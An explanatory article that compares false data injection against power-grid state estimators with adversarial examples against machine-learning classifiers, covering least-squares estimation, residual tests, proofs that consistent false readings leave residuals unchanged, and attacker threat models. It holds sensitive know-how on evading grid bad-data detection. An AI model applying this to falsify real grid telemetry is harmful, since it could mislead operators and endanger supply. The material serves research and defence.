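# False data injection against power-grid state estimation and its kinship with adversarial examples

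## State estimation in power grids and adversarial examples: the basics

False data injection means deliberately altering meter readings in a power grid to distort the output of the state estimator, the program that computes the condition of the network for the control room. An adversarial example is an input, such as an image or a computer file, that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a trained model give a wrong output. In both cases, a procedure that handles random errors well can fail when someone chooses the errors.

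Fred Schweppe and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the theory of power-grid state estimation, including checks for faulty readings, in 1970. Research on spammers who reword their messages to get past a learned filter began in 2004. In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter described false data injection and showed that false readings pass the checks for faulty readings if they agree with one another. Two groups independently reported adversarial examples against neural networks in 2013.

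### What a control room measures, and why it estimates

A transmission grid consists of nodes, which engineers call buses, and the lines and transformers that connect them. Generators feed power in at some nodes, and towns and factories draw it out at others. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, the journal version of their 2009 paper, list the usual readings: the voltage at a node, the power entering or leaving the network there, and the flow along a line. Substations also report whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market in a large part of the eastern United States, once installed a new estimator that took in 46,837 telemetry points, according to FMLink's *New PJM state estimator provides big picture of the transmission grid*.

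These readings depend on a smaller set of quantities, called the state of the grid. Schweppe and Wildes (1970), in *Power System Static-State Estimation, Part I*, defined the static state as the voltage magnitude and voltage angle at every node. Voltage in an alternating-current grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and the angle at a node is how far its voltage is ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference node in that cycle. The magnitudes and angles, together with the electrical properties of the lines, determine every power flow in the network. The estimator works backwards from the readings to the state.

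The power engineer Anjan Bose describes how state estimation began in the foreword to Vinnakota and Nuthalapati's *Experiences on Use of State Estimator in Power System Operations* (2024). In the mid-1960s, engineers first tried to give operators an "on-line power flow", a calculation of all the flows directly from live measurements. It would not converge, because every reading carried some noise and the algorithm could not find node voltages that satisfied them all. Bose credits Schweppe with realizing that operators should instead look for the voltages that best match the readings as a whole. Extra meters then became useful, because each additional reading made the estimate more accurate. American Electric Power built the first experimental estimator in the United States, and in 1978 the first control system from a commercial vendor to include one went into service at Wisconsin Electric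 Power.

The estimate also fills gaps in the data, and PJM's *Real-time Dispatch* (2022), part of the company's tariff, requires the estimator to describe conditions even at nodes with no real-time information. In the lecture slides *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, Kundur compares the estimator to a filter between the raw measurements and all the other programs in the control centre.

### What depends on the estimate

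The oldest use of the estimated state is contingency analysis. A program starts from that state, calculates what would happen if a particular line or generator failed, and repeats this for a long list of possible failures (3,000 in the PJM system, according to FMLink). Kundur calls a grid "insecure" if it meets all its limits now but would break one after a single failure. Operators act before the failure happens, for instance by raising one generator's output and lowering another's. ReliabilityFirst (2023), one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability in the United States, likewise describes the required "real-time assessment" as an evaluation of conditions both as they are and as they would be after a contingency.

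Operators also use the state estimate for dispatch. For every five-minute interval, PJM computes the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading the network, using the generator outputs, loads, losses and line flows from the latest estimate. PJM (2020) defines the locational marginal price as the marginal price of energy at the place of delivery or receipt, and derives it from the most recently approved dispatch solution. When a line reaches its limit, the dispatcher has to run generators out of cost order, and prices at different places diverge. A wrong estimate of the flow on a heavily loaded line can therefore change what people pay, even if no equipment is in danger.

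Vinnakota and Nuthalapati write that work at a grid operator nearly stops when the estimator no longer produces valid solutions. Support staff try to restore it within 20 minutes because a longer outage becomes a compliance issue under reliability rules. If PJM cannot approve a new dispatch solution, the last approved one stays in force or staff dispatch generators by hand. These procedures deal with an estimator that has visibly failed, whereas false data injection aims to keep the estimator running while it gives a plausible but wrong answer.

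### The measurement model and the estimate

Let n be the number of state variables and m the number of readings. The vector x holds the state, the vector z holds the readings, and e holds the unknown measurement errors. The general measurement model is

z = h(x) + e,

where the function h gives the readings that perfect meters would produce in state x.

In the AC model, h contains the full nonlinear equations of alternating-current power flow. It covers both real power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which moves back and forth between the network and its equipment and affects voltage. The DC model is a linear approximation. Despite its name it describes the same alternating-current grid, but it leaves out reactive power and treats voltage magnitudes as fixed, so that only the angles remain as state variables. The flow along a line is then the difference between the angles at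 its two ends, divided by a constant that belongs to the line. The measurement model becomes

z = Hx + e,

where H is a table of constants with m rows and n columns. Each row of H states how one meter's reading depends on the state.

The weighted least-squares estimate, written x̂, is the state that minimizes

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²,

the sum over all meters of the squared gap between the actual reading and the reading that state x implies, each divided by the variance σᵢ² of that meter's error. An accurate meter has a small variance and so counts for more: halving a meter's standard deviation multiplies its weight by four. Kekatos, in lecture notes from Purdue University, derives the same formula from probability theory. If the errors follow a normal distribution, x̂ is the state under which the observed readings are most likely.

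For the linear model the minimum has an exact formula,

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W is the diagonal matrix of the weights 1/σᵢ² and the superscript T marks a transposed matrix. The formula needs H to have full rank, which means that the meters between them determine every state variable. The AC model has no such formula. Abur, Kezunovic and Meliopoulos (2002), in *Enhanced State Estimation by Advanced Substation Monitoring*, set out the usual procedure: begin with a guess, replace h by its linear approximation near that guess, solve the linear problem for a correction, and repeat until the corrections become negligible.

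Bose recalls that least squares always produced an answer where the on-line power flow had failed. But Silva Saravia (2022), reporting on a project at American Electric Power, writes that the conventional estimator gives one snapshot a minute and is known for failing to converge when the grid is under critical stress, which is when operators need it most. The project added a linear estimator that runs 30 times a second. It uses phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current and their phase angles against a common clock. These readings make the measurement model linear without approximation. Most of the theory of false data injection started from the DC model, and Liu and colleagues themselves caution that it loses accuracy on large systems.

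### Three meters

A junction where two lines merge into one illustrates the method. The incoming lines carry flows of 60 and 40, and the joint line carries 100. For simplicity, the state consists of the two incoming flows, so n = 2. Each of the three lines has an equally accurate meter, so m = 3. The rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), because the third meter measures the sum of the two flows.

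With readings of 60, 40 and 100, the estimate reproduces the flows exactly. If the first meter falsely reads 70, the incoming readings add up to 110 while the third meter still shows 100. Least squares spreads this discrepancy of 10 evenly over the three meters. It estimates incoming flows of 66.7 and 36.7, and therefore 103.3 on the joint line, so each reading differs from its estimated value by 3.3.

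The false reading has distorted the estimate for the second line as well as its own. The second flow is really 40 and its meter works perfectly, but its estimate has dropped to 36.7.

### Testing the residual

The residual is the difference between the actual readings and those that the estimated state implies:

r = z − Hx̂.

In the example, the residual is r = (3.3, 3.3, −3.3). Its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 5.8. Bad data detection, as engineers call it, raises an alarm when this length, or a similar measure, exceeds a threshold.

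Meters are never exact, so some residual is normal, and the chi-squared test sets a threshold for how much. To calculate J(x̂), the minimum that the estimator found, each residual is divided by its meter's standard deviation and squared, and the results are added up. If all errors are random and normally distributed, J(x̂) follows the chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, because n of the m readings are in effect used to fix the state. The operator chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the distribution gives the threshold. The example has one degree of freedom, so a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent gives a threshold of 3.84. If the meters have a standard deviation of 2, J(x̂) is 33.3/4 = 8.3 and the alarm goes off. If the standard deviation is 3, J(x̂) is 33.3/9 = 3.7 and the 10-unit error goes undetected.

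An alarm of this sort does not point to a meter. The largest normalized residual test is meant to do that. Errors reach the residual through a matrix that Abur and colleagues call S:

r = Se, with S = I − H(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW,

where I is the identity matrix. Each column of S shows how an error in one meter spreads over all the residuals. From S and the meters' variances one can calculate how much each residual should vary when all meters are sound. Dividing each residual by its own expected standard deviation gives the normalized residuals, and the reading with the largest one, if it exceeds a threshold, becomes the suspect. Liu and colleagues trace the method to Schweppe's group in 1970, who proposed removing the suspect, estimating again and repeating until the remaining readings pass. Handschin and colleagues proposed in 1975 to search for suspect readings in groups.

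In the three-meter example, the method cannot identify the faulty meter because all three normalized residuals are equal (2.9, for a standard deviation of 2). No other statistic could identify it either, because flows of 70 and 30 with a faulty second meter would produce the same readings, as would flows of 70 and 40 with a faulty third. One surplus reading is enough to detect an error, but locating it takes more. If a fourth meter is added on the first line and reads 60, the estimates become 64 and 38, and the normalized residuals are 3.9 for the faulty meter, 2.6 for its neighbour on the same line and 1.6 for each of the others. Without the faulty reading, the remaining three agree perfectly.

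Engineers call this surplus redundancy, and test systems have plenty of it. The 300-node network that Liu and colleagues used in simulations has 1,122 meters. The DC model sets one node's angle to zero, which leaves 299 state variables and 823 degrees of freedom. In a network this large, the two tests differ in what they catch. When all the meters work properly, the chi-squared total averages 823, and the threshold for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is about 891. A single bad reading with a normalized residual of 5 adds 25 to the total, which is usually too little to set off the alarm. The largest normalized residual test would identify it, because a residual of 5 very rarely occurs by chance, even among 1,122 meters.

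Both tests depend on H being correct. If a breaker is open but the control centre records it as closed, the model describes the wrong network. Abur and colleagues found in 2002 that estimators which handled most meter errors were still vulnerable to mistakes of this kind. The tests also depend on meter errors being accidental, because accidental errors seldom match.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

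A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of several classes. It might label an email as spam or legitimate, or an image as one of a thousand kinds of object. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the function's parameters until it gives the right labels on a large collection of examples. Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. For example, a malware detector might label a file malicious when the score is above zero. The residual test also compares a score with a threshold, but its score comes from the known physics of the grid, while a classifier's score comes from patterns in its training examples.

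The definition of an adversarial example needs a limit on the alteration, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. This limit, called the perturbation budget, requires the altered input x′ to satisfy d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, where d measures distance from the original input x and d_max is the largest distance allowed. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, explain how the choice of distance shapes the result. Limiting the ℓ₂ norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) or the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any one pixel) produces a faint disturbance over the whole image. Limiting the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the absolute changes) leads to large changes in a few pixels, similar to salt-and-pepper noise. For other inputs, the natural budget is a count, such as the number of words altered in an email.

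Research on attacks against classifiers began with spam filters. Biggio and Roli start their history with the 2004 paper *Adversarial Classification*, in which Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that almost all data-mining methods assumed that the source of the data was unaffected by the classifier, whereas a spammer adapts to it. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter completely and studied how much an attacker could learn by probing it. The filters in this early work were mostly linear, scoring a message by adding up the weights of its words. A few changes to heavily weighted words could get a message through while leaving it readable.

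*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended this line of work to nonlinear classifiers. It used the gradient of the classifier's score to find the change to an input that lowers the score fastest. In one example, a linear classifier labelled an altered handwritten "3" as a "7". The changes could total at most 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels, about 2.5 per cent of the possible range. The more serious test used detectors of malicious PDF files, trained and tested on 500 malicious and 500 harmless documents. Removing content can break a PDF file, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords, up to a fixed number. Adding between 5 and 10 was enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks resisted the plain gradient method better, but were evaded more often when the search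 also favoured files that resembled harmless ones.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached the same phenomenon from another direction and named it "adversarial examples". According to Biggio and Roli, the group was trying to understand what deep networks learn. It looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting to see visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes it found were almost invisible. In one demonstration, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, where 1 is the full range of a pixel, or less than two grey levels out of 255.

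The comparison between chosen distortions and random noise matters most for the parallel with power grids. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, chosen distortions averaging 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in the same network, so testing with random noise alone would have made the network appear robust.

The altered images could also fool networks other than the one they were made for. The small network misclassified 20.3 per cent of the images made to fool a somewhat larger one, and some altered images fooled networks trained on entirely separate data. *Intriguing properties* also reported adversarial examples for simple linear classifiers, though many readers thought the problem was specific to deep networks. A follow-up, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), stressed that linear models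 have the same problem.

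## What each field assumes about the attacker

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a defence proposed without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker without limits could rewrite the classifier's parameters. Attack results need a threat model too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, gives the example of a hidden trigger planted during training and a printed patch that only degrades a system's performance. The success rates of these two attacks measure different risks, so they cannot be compared directly. Comparing a grid attack with an attack on images requires the same caution.

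### What an attack on the state estimator requires

Liu and colleagues describe the requirements of false data injection as strong. The attacker must know the network's current configuration, especially its topology, meaning which lines connect which nodes. The topology and the electrical properties of the lines determine the matrix H of the measurement model, and they assume the attacker knows H completely. Topology changes often, because operators take equipment out of service for daily maintenance and other equipment fails without warning. Normally only the power company's control centre has the current topology, and companies restrict physical access to control centres.

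The attacker must also alter readings, either at the meters, many of which are in protected substations, or on the way to the estimator. Liu and colleagues model this obstacle in two ways. In one scenario the attacker can reach only certain meters, for example those in a locked box outside a building. In the other, the attacker can reach every meter but has the resources to compromise at most k of them. In both scenarios the errors can be any size, as long as the false readings agree with some possible state of the grid.

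Liu and colleagues distinguish random attacks, where the attacker accepts any wrong estimate, from targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a specific error in chosen state variables. They also consider a stricter targeted attack that leaves the estimates of all other state variables unchanged, in case the control room can check them.

Liu and colleagues also point out that control-room staff usually take part in decisions and that experienced operators may recognize the anomalies an attack causes, but their mathematical model leaves operators out. An estimate that showed a line carrying ten times its capacity would pass the residual test if the readings were consistent with one another, although any operator would question it. "Undetectable" in this literature therefore usually means undetectable by one numerical test.

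### Attacks on control systems, by knowledge and access

False data injection is one of many ways to attack a system that measures and controls a physical process. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies such attacks by three kinds of resource. Model knowledge is what the attacker knows beforehand about the process, its controller and its alarm. Disclosure resources are the data channels the attacker can read. Disruption resources are the channels or equipment the attacker can interfere with.

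An eavesdropper has only disclosure resources and cannot disturb anything. A denial-of-service attacker blocks data and needs no model; the missing data are obvious, but staff may blame a poor network connection. A replay attacker records normal readings and resends them later, perhaps while damaging the plant. An attacker who controls every sensor channel needs no model for this, but one who controls only some channels may need to know how the process behaves. A zero-dynamics attacker needs exact knowledge of the process to issue false commands whose effects do not show in the sensor readings. The covert attacker has the most resources, with detailed knowledge of the system and access to all its sensors and actuators.

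Teixeira and colleagues place the grid attacks closest to bias injection, in which the attacker adds a constant error to the data without reading it. The grid studies use static models, which treat each set of readings separately. In the DC model, the same false addition is consistent in any grid state, so an attacker who knows H does not need to know the current state.

Teixeira and colleagues consider an attack stealthy if the residual stays below the alarm threshold at every moment, and successful if it drives the physical process out of its safe range. For success, Liu and colleagues require only that the estimate be wrong. A false reading in a feedback loop can move a valve or a motor directly, whereas a wrong estimate in a grid control room has physical effects only when an operator or a dispatch program acts on it.

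Teixeira and colleagues observed that most earlier work on control-system security assumed an attacker with extensive knowledge and access. Few studies had considered less powerful attackers, or attacks that are detectable in principle but do not set off the usual alarms.

### What the attacker of a classifier knows and changes

Machine learning researchers classify attacks by when they happen. An adversarial example is an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data to corrupt the model itself. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, distinguish poisoning that lowers a model's general performance from a backdoor, which makes the model misclassify only inputs that carry a chosen trigger. *From Approximation to Emergence*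 (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, explains that a defence against evasion need not help against poisoning. For example, training a classifier to withstand small changes to its inputs may leave a backdoor in place.

False data injection corresponds to evasion because the attacker changes live readings without changing the estimator. The residual test has no training data to poison, but poisoning becomes possible once a utility adds a detector trained on past readings.

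Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker lacks the complete model but may have the training data, or may be able to submit a limited number of queries and see the predicted class or its probability. Such an attacker can also build a substitute model, find altered inputs that it misclassifies, and hope the real model misclassifies them too.

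Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against white-box attackers, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows its design. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Liu and colleagues' assumption that the attacker knows H corresponds to white-box access. By Carlini and colleagues' standard, H would make a poor secret, because a utility cannot readily change the electrical properties of its lines after a leak.

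Most research on attacks against image classifiers gives the attacker an image drawn at random from the data and a perturbation budget of ε in some norm, such as the maximum norm (ℓ∞). Researchers chose small budgets so that the correct label would stay the same and any other answer from the classifier would be an error.

### The dispute over norm budgets

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real attackers who work under these rules and found no compelling case in which one needed an altered input that nobody could distinguish from the original. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright check, but can crop or re-film the picture as long as the match remains watchable. Spammers and malware writers can build their inputs from scratch, provided the message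 arrives or the program runs. A person in disguise only has to avoid looking suspicious, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything.

They rejected the most common motivating example, a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it, because knocking the sign over takes less effort and no knowledge of machine learning. They also criticized norms as a measure of how noticeable a change is to people. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most images the change is large in any of the usual norms.

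Gilmer and colleagues supported their argument with an experiment on a defence that Madry and colleagues had designed for a classifier of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken the defence within its stated budget. Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels, by large amounts, so that each digit remained legible, and the defended classifier got every image wrong. A cruder attack, which used no information about the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. The defence promised robustness only to small changes, so neither attack refutes it. But they show that a classifier can be robust within a norm budget and still fail completely against other changes that leave the digit readable.

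Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of it. His co-authors reasoned that a classifier which errs on more of its possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that security depends more on how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and carry it over to other models. According to the paper, Goodfellow and two colleagues had meant norm-bounded examples as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would work elsewhere, but by 2018 they had not.

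Carlini and colleagues, who again included Goodfellow, conceded that norm budgets are "highly limited" and do not match real threats well, but defended them as a well-defined exercise. They wrote that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against those too.

In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) answered with the real case of ad-blockers that recognize advertisements by their appearance. The ad-blocker runs on the user's own computer, so advertising networks can download it and study its classifier, which gives them white-box access. The networks want to get particular advertisements past it without the user noticing anything odd about them. The researchers misled all seven visual detectors they tested. Ad-blocking satisfies the standard assumptions unusually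 well, so it shows that such attackers exist but not that they are common.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, took up the objection that the norm-bounded attacker is too weak, because real attackers need not keep their changes small, and also too strong, because few of them control the whole input. They nevertheless defended norm robustness as a minimal requirement for using models where security matters. They argued that a mathematical guarantee needs a formula, and no formula captures whether two images mean the same thing. Certification methods can also extend to changes such as rotation if the budget limits the angle instead of the pixels.

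Practice has changed less than the debate might suggest. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the model fully, and mostly limited the attacker's changes by a norm. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes white-box attacks as the focus of rigorous evaluation and also limits changes by a norm. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, but its experiments still use the maximum norm.

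Other researchers have tried to base the budget on real-world conditions or human judgment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a 2025 work on robust training, replaces small changes with visible natural ones, such as different lighting or weather. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts voted on which changes to images were imperceptible. The vote led to a limit of 16 grey levels out of 255 for each pixel under the maximum norm, and a limit of one altered pixel when the budget counted pixels instead.

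Evidence about real attackers mostly supports Gilmer's side. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the threat models of the six most studied attacks. They found that all six could occur in practice, but that research often assumed too much access. For instance, studies of black-box evasion assumed more queries than attackers could realistically make, and studies of poisoning assumed control over too much of the training data. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not find a real attacker who used gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot normally query network intrusion detectors, and that the traffic measurements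 these detectors use depend on one another. Measurements in power grids also depend on one another.

### The two attackers side by side

In *ConAML*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) adapted the threat model of machine learning to learned detectors in physical systems. Work on images assumes that the attacker sees every pixel and can change each one independently. In a power grid or a water plant, sensors are spread over a wide area, and the attacker can read and change only those already compromised. The altered readings must still add up wherever lines meet, as in the three-meter example. The attacker must also finish before the sensors take their next readings.

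The table compares this model with the assumptions of Liu and colleagues and with the usual rules for images.

| | State estimator | Image classifier | Learned detector in a physical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | The current network configuration, and so H | White-box: the whole model. Black-box: answers to queries, or a substitute model | The compromised readings, the linear laws that connect them, and data resembling the training data, but not the model |
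| Which inputs can change | Certain meters, or any k meters | Usually every pixel | Compromised sensors only |
| How far | Any amount, if the readings fit a possible state | At most ε in a chosen norm | As far as physical laws and built-in checks allow |
| To what end | Any wrong estimate, or a specific one | Any wrong label, or a specific one | A wrong classification |
| Hidden from whom | The residual test, and possibly operators | A person looking at the image | Built-in data checks and operators |

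People and machines play different roles in the first two columns. An altered image has to deceive a machine without a person noticing the change. False meter readings have to pass an automated test in order to mislead the people and programs that rely on the estimate.

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes evasion as a search for the smallest change that alters a model's output, where the right measure of change depends on the application. Zhu writes that norms are often a "mathematically convenient surrogate" for that measure. For the grid, a natural measure is the number of compromised meters, because each one takes effort to reach. Engineers call an attack on only a few meters sparse. The grid attacker thus has more in common with early spammers, who changed a limited number of words, than with the attacker of an image classifier. Large changes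 to a few meter readings can go unnoticed if the readings are consistent with each other, unlike large changes to a few pixels, which a viewer may notice.

The junction with three meters shows that whether altered readings agree with one another does not depend only on how small the changes are. The true readings are 60, 40 and 100. Suppose an attacker changes them to 70, 40 and 110. Two readings are wrong by 10, but the three still add up, so the residual is zero and the estimator accepts a flow of 70 on the first line. If the attacker instead changes them to 63, 43 and 97, no reading is off by more than 3, yet the whole change appears in the residual. With meters that have a standard deviation of 2, J(x̂) is 6.75, above the threshold of 3.84, and the alarm goes off. The estimates also remain 60 and 40, so the attacker gains nothing.

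The measurement manifold is the set of all noise-free readings that the physics allows. In the DC model it is flat and has as many dimensions as there are state variables. In the 300-node network of Liu and colleagues, changes consistent with the physics therefore lie in a 299-dimensional subspace of the 1,122-dimensional measurement space, but they can be any size. A norm budget allows changes in any direction in that space but limits their size.

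These assumptions affect how far results carry over from one field to the other. Carlini and colleagues defend norm budgets, which limit the size of an attacker's changes, by arguing that failure against small changes implies failure against realistic attacks. This holds if the realistic attacker can make those small changes. An attacker who controls ten meters and must respect the physics of the grid usually cannot. A learned detector may therefore stop this attacker even if it fails when every reading shifts slightly. Another detector may withstand all such shifts but miss a large, consistent change to a few readings. Li and colleagues accordingly formulated the attack with the physical laws as constraints instead of relying on a limit on its size.

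## Proofs that consistent false data leave the residual unchanged

### Undetectable errors before 2009

Power engineers knew by the 1980s that some combinations of meter errors do not change the residual. Clements and Davis (1986), in *Multiple Bad Data Detectability and Identifiability*, explained this geometrically. An error in one meter moves the residual in a fixed direction, given by that meter's column of the matrix S. To test whether a group of suspect meters could have caused an alarm, they checked whether the residual lies in the subspace spanned by those meters' columns. Some meters have a zero column, so the method cannot detect their errors, and others share a direction, so it cannot tell which of them is at fault.

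A measurement is critical if the other meters could not determine the whole state without it. No other reading can contradict it, so the estimate always matches it exactly. Its residual is always zero, and an error in it does not change the other residuals. Clements and Davis extended the idea to critical k-tuples, which are sets of k meters whose loss would leave part of the state undetermined, although losing only some of them would not. Engineers can use the residuals to locate up to k − 2 gross errors within such a set. They can detect k − 1 or k errors but cannot tell which meters are wrong.

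In the three-meter example, any two meters form a critical pair, so the residual revealed the false reading of 70 but could not locate it. With a fourth meter on the first line, the second and third meters still form a critical pair. The first meter now belongs only to critical triples, so the test could identify it.

The rule that k errors in a critical k-tuple are detectable holds for accidental errors. When k is two or more, the errors stay completely hidden only if they occur in one exact proportion. In the junction, for example, the errors in the first and third meters must be equal. Engineers could reasonably ignore this exception for independent faults, but an attacker can choose the proportion.

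A single mistake about the network can also make many readings wrong in a matching way. If a breaker is recorded in the wrong position, for example, the control centre misinterprets all the readings around it. *Robust Topology Error Identification*, a thesis chapter on such mistakes, calls the result "conforming" bad data and warns that methods based on large residuals may miss it. Wu and Liu (1989), in *Detection of topology errors by state estimation*, derived conditions under which residuals reveal a wrongly recorded line outage, split node or switched capacitor, and confirmed them on a 30-node test network. Clements and Davis (1988), in *Detection and identification of topology errors in electric power systems*, proved that residuals cannot reveal errors on critical branches, lines whose removal would leave part of the state undetermined.

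*False Analog Data Injection Attack Towards Topology Errors* (2018) restates the algebra of these topology errors, which is almost the same as that of false data injection. Let H₁ describe the true network and H₂ the network that the control centre wrongly assumes. The readings are H₁x + e, which equals H₂x + (H₁ − H₂)x + e. The mistake therefore acts like an extra error of (H₁ − H₂)x in the readings. This extra error has no effect on the residual if it equals H₂c for some vector c.

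### The theorem of 2009

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that engineers had already noticed this weakness, citing Wu and Liu's paper on topology errors. They described their work as the first to study it from an attacker's point of view. They proved that if the readings z pass the residual test and an attacker adds a vector a = Hc, for some vector c, then the altered readings z + a also pass.

The proof takes two steps. The first is to put the altered readings into the formula for the weighted least-squares estimate:

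x̂ₐ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc)
= (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c
= x̂ + c.

The first term in the second line is the original estimate. In the second term, a matrix multiplies its own inverse and only c remains. The false data therefore shift the estimate by exactly c. The second step is to calculate the new residual:

rₐ = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r.

The change in the readings and the change in the values that the estimate implies are both Hc, so they cancel.

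Liu and colleagues stated the theorem for the length of the residual, but their proof shows that every entry of the residual stays the same, so the largest normalized residual test and the chi-squared test both fail. Changing the meter weights would not help, because W drops out of the calculation. A lower threshold would only produce more false alarms, since the altered readings set off the alarm exactly when the genuine ones would have.

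Conversely, if an alteration a leaves the residual unchanged, then a = H(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWa, which has the form Hc. In the DC model, therefore, only consistent alterations leave the residual exactly unchanged.

The result also holds when the meters are noisy. Suppose the three meters at the junction read 61, 39 and 102 when the true flows are 60 and 40. The estimate is 61.7 and 39.7, and the residual is (−0.7, −0.7, 0.7). If an attacker adds 10 to the first and third readings, the readings become 71, 39 and 112. The estimate becomes 71.7 and 39.7, but the residual does not change. With perfect meters, the same alteration produces the readings of 70, 40 and 110 from the previous section, and the residual is zero.

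A shorter argument explains why the theorem does not depend on least squares. The genuine readings are Hx + e, so the altered ones are

Hx + e + Hc = H(x + c) + e.

These are exactly the readings that uncompromised meters with the same noise would give if the grid were in state x + c. *Structural-constrained Methods for the Identification of Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) concludes that no method relying on the measurement model alone can detect such an attack. Detection needs further information, such as which states are plausible.

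The proof requires the attacker to use the same H as the estimator. An attacker with an outdated matrix H′ would add H′c, which differs from the consistent alteration Hc by (H′ − H)c. Unless this difference is itself consistent, it changes the residual, and it grows in proportion to c. A small change based on slightly wrong information might therefore go undetected, but a large one would not.

### How many meters the attacker needs

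An attacker who controls every meter can choose any c. For each meter outside the attacker's control, the corresponding entry of Hc must be zero. An attacker who controls k meters therefore faces m − k homogeneous equations in the n unknown entries of c. Such a system always has a nonzero solution when it has fewer equations than unknowns, so a consistent alteration always exists if k is greater than m − n. Liu and colleagues prove the same result from the ranks of the matrices.

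At the junction, m − n is 1, so control of any two meters is enough. In the 300-node network described earlier, an attack is guaranteed to exist once the attacker controls any 824 of the 1,122 meters, or nearly three quarters. A well-chosen set can be far smaller, because most readings depend on only a few state variables and a single critical measurement is enough to falsify part of the state.

No consistent alteration exists if the untouched meters alone can determine the whole state. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) uses this fact to look for the smallest set of meters to secure so that an attacker cannot secretly change certain state variables.

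Where a consistent alteration exists, the linear model puts no limit on its size. If adding Hc to the measurements leaves the residual unchanged, so does adding 10Hc. Liu and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate can therefore be arbitrarily large. In a real grid, the equipment's physical limits, operators' attention and the nonlinearity of power flow all restrict this error.

### Errors that hide in the tolerated noise

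If the attacker's meters allow no consistent alteration, the residual has to change, but the test tolerates some residual because meters are noisy. Let τ be the alarm threshold for the length of the residual. The unused tolerance is τₐ = τ − ‖z − Hx̂‖, and any alteration that adds a residual no longer than τₐ is certain to pass. Liu and colleagues proved that such an alteration can shift the estimate by at most

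τₐ√λ.

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that depends on H, the meter weights and which meters the attacker controls. Its square root is the largest estimation error the attacker can cause per unit of added residual.

Suppose an attacker controls only the first meter at the junction. Adding s to its reading adds a residual of length 0.58s and shifts the estimate by a length of 0.75s, so their ratio √λ is 1.29. With a standard deviation of 2 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, τ is 3.92. If the other readings are perfect, the attacker can add at most 6.8 to the first reading, which moves the estimated flows from 60 and 40 to 64.5 and 37.7. An attacker who also controls the third meter has no limit on how much they can add.

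Any alteration within the bound is certain to pass. A larger alteration may also pass if the residual it adds happens to cancel some of the residual from ordinary noise.

### The security index

Defenders need to know which readings are easiest to falsify. Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson, in *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks*, proposed to measure this by the smallest number of meters that must change together. For meter k, the security index is

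αₖ = min ‖Hc‖₀ subject to (Hc)ₖ = 1,

where ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of a vector. The condition requires the reading of meter k to change. The value 1 is arbitrary, since scaling an alteration does not affect the number of meters involved.

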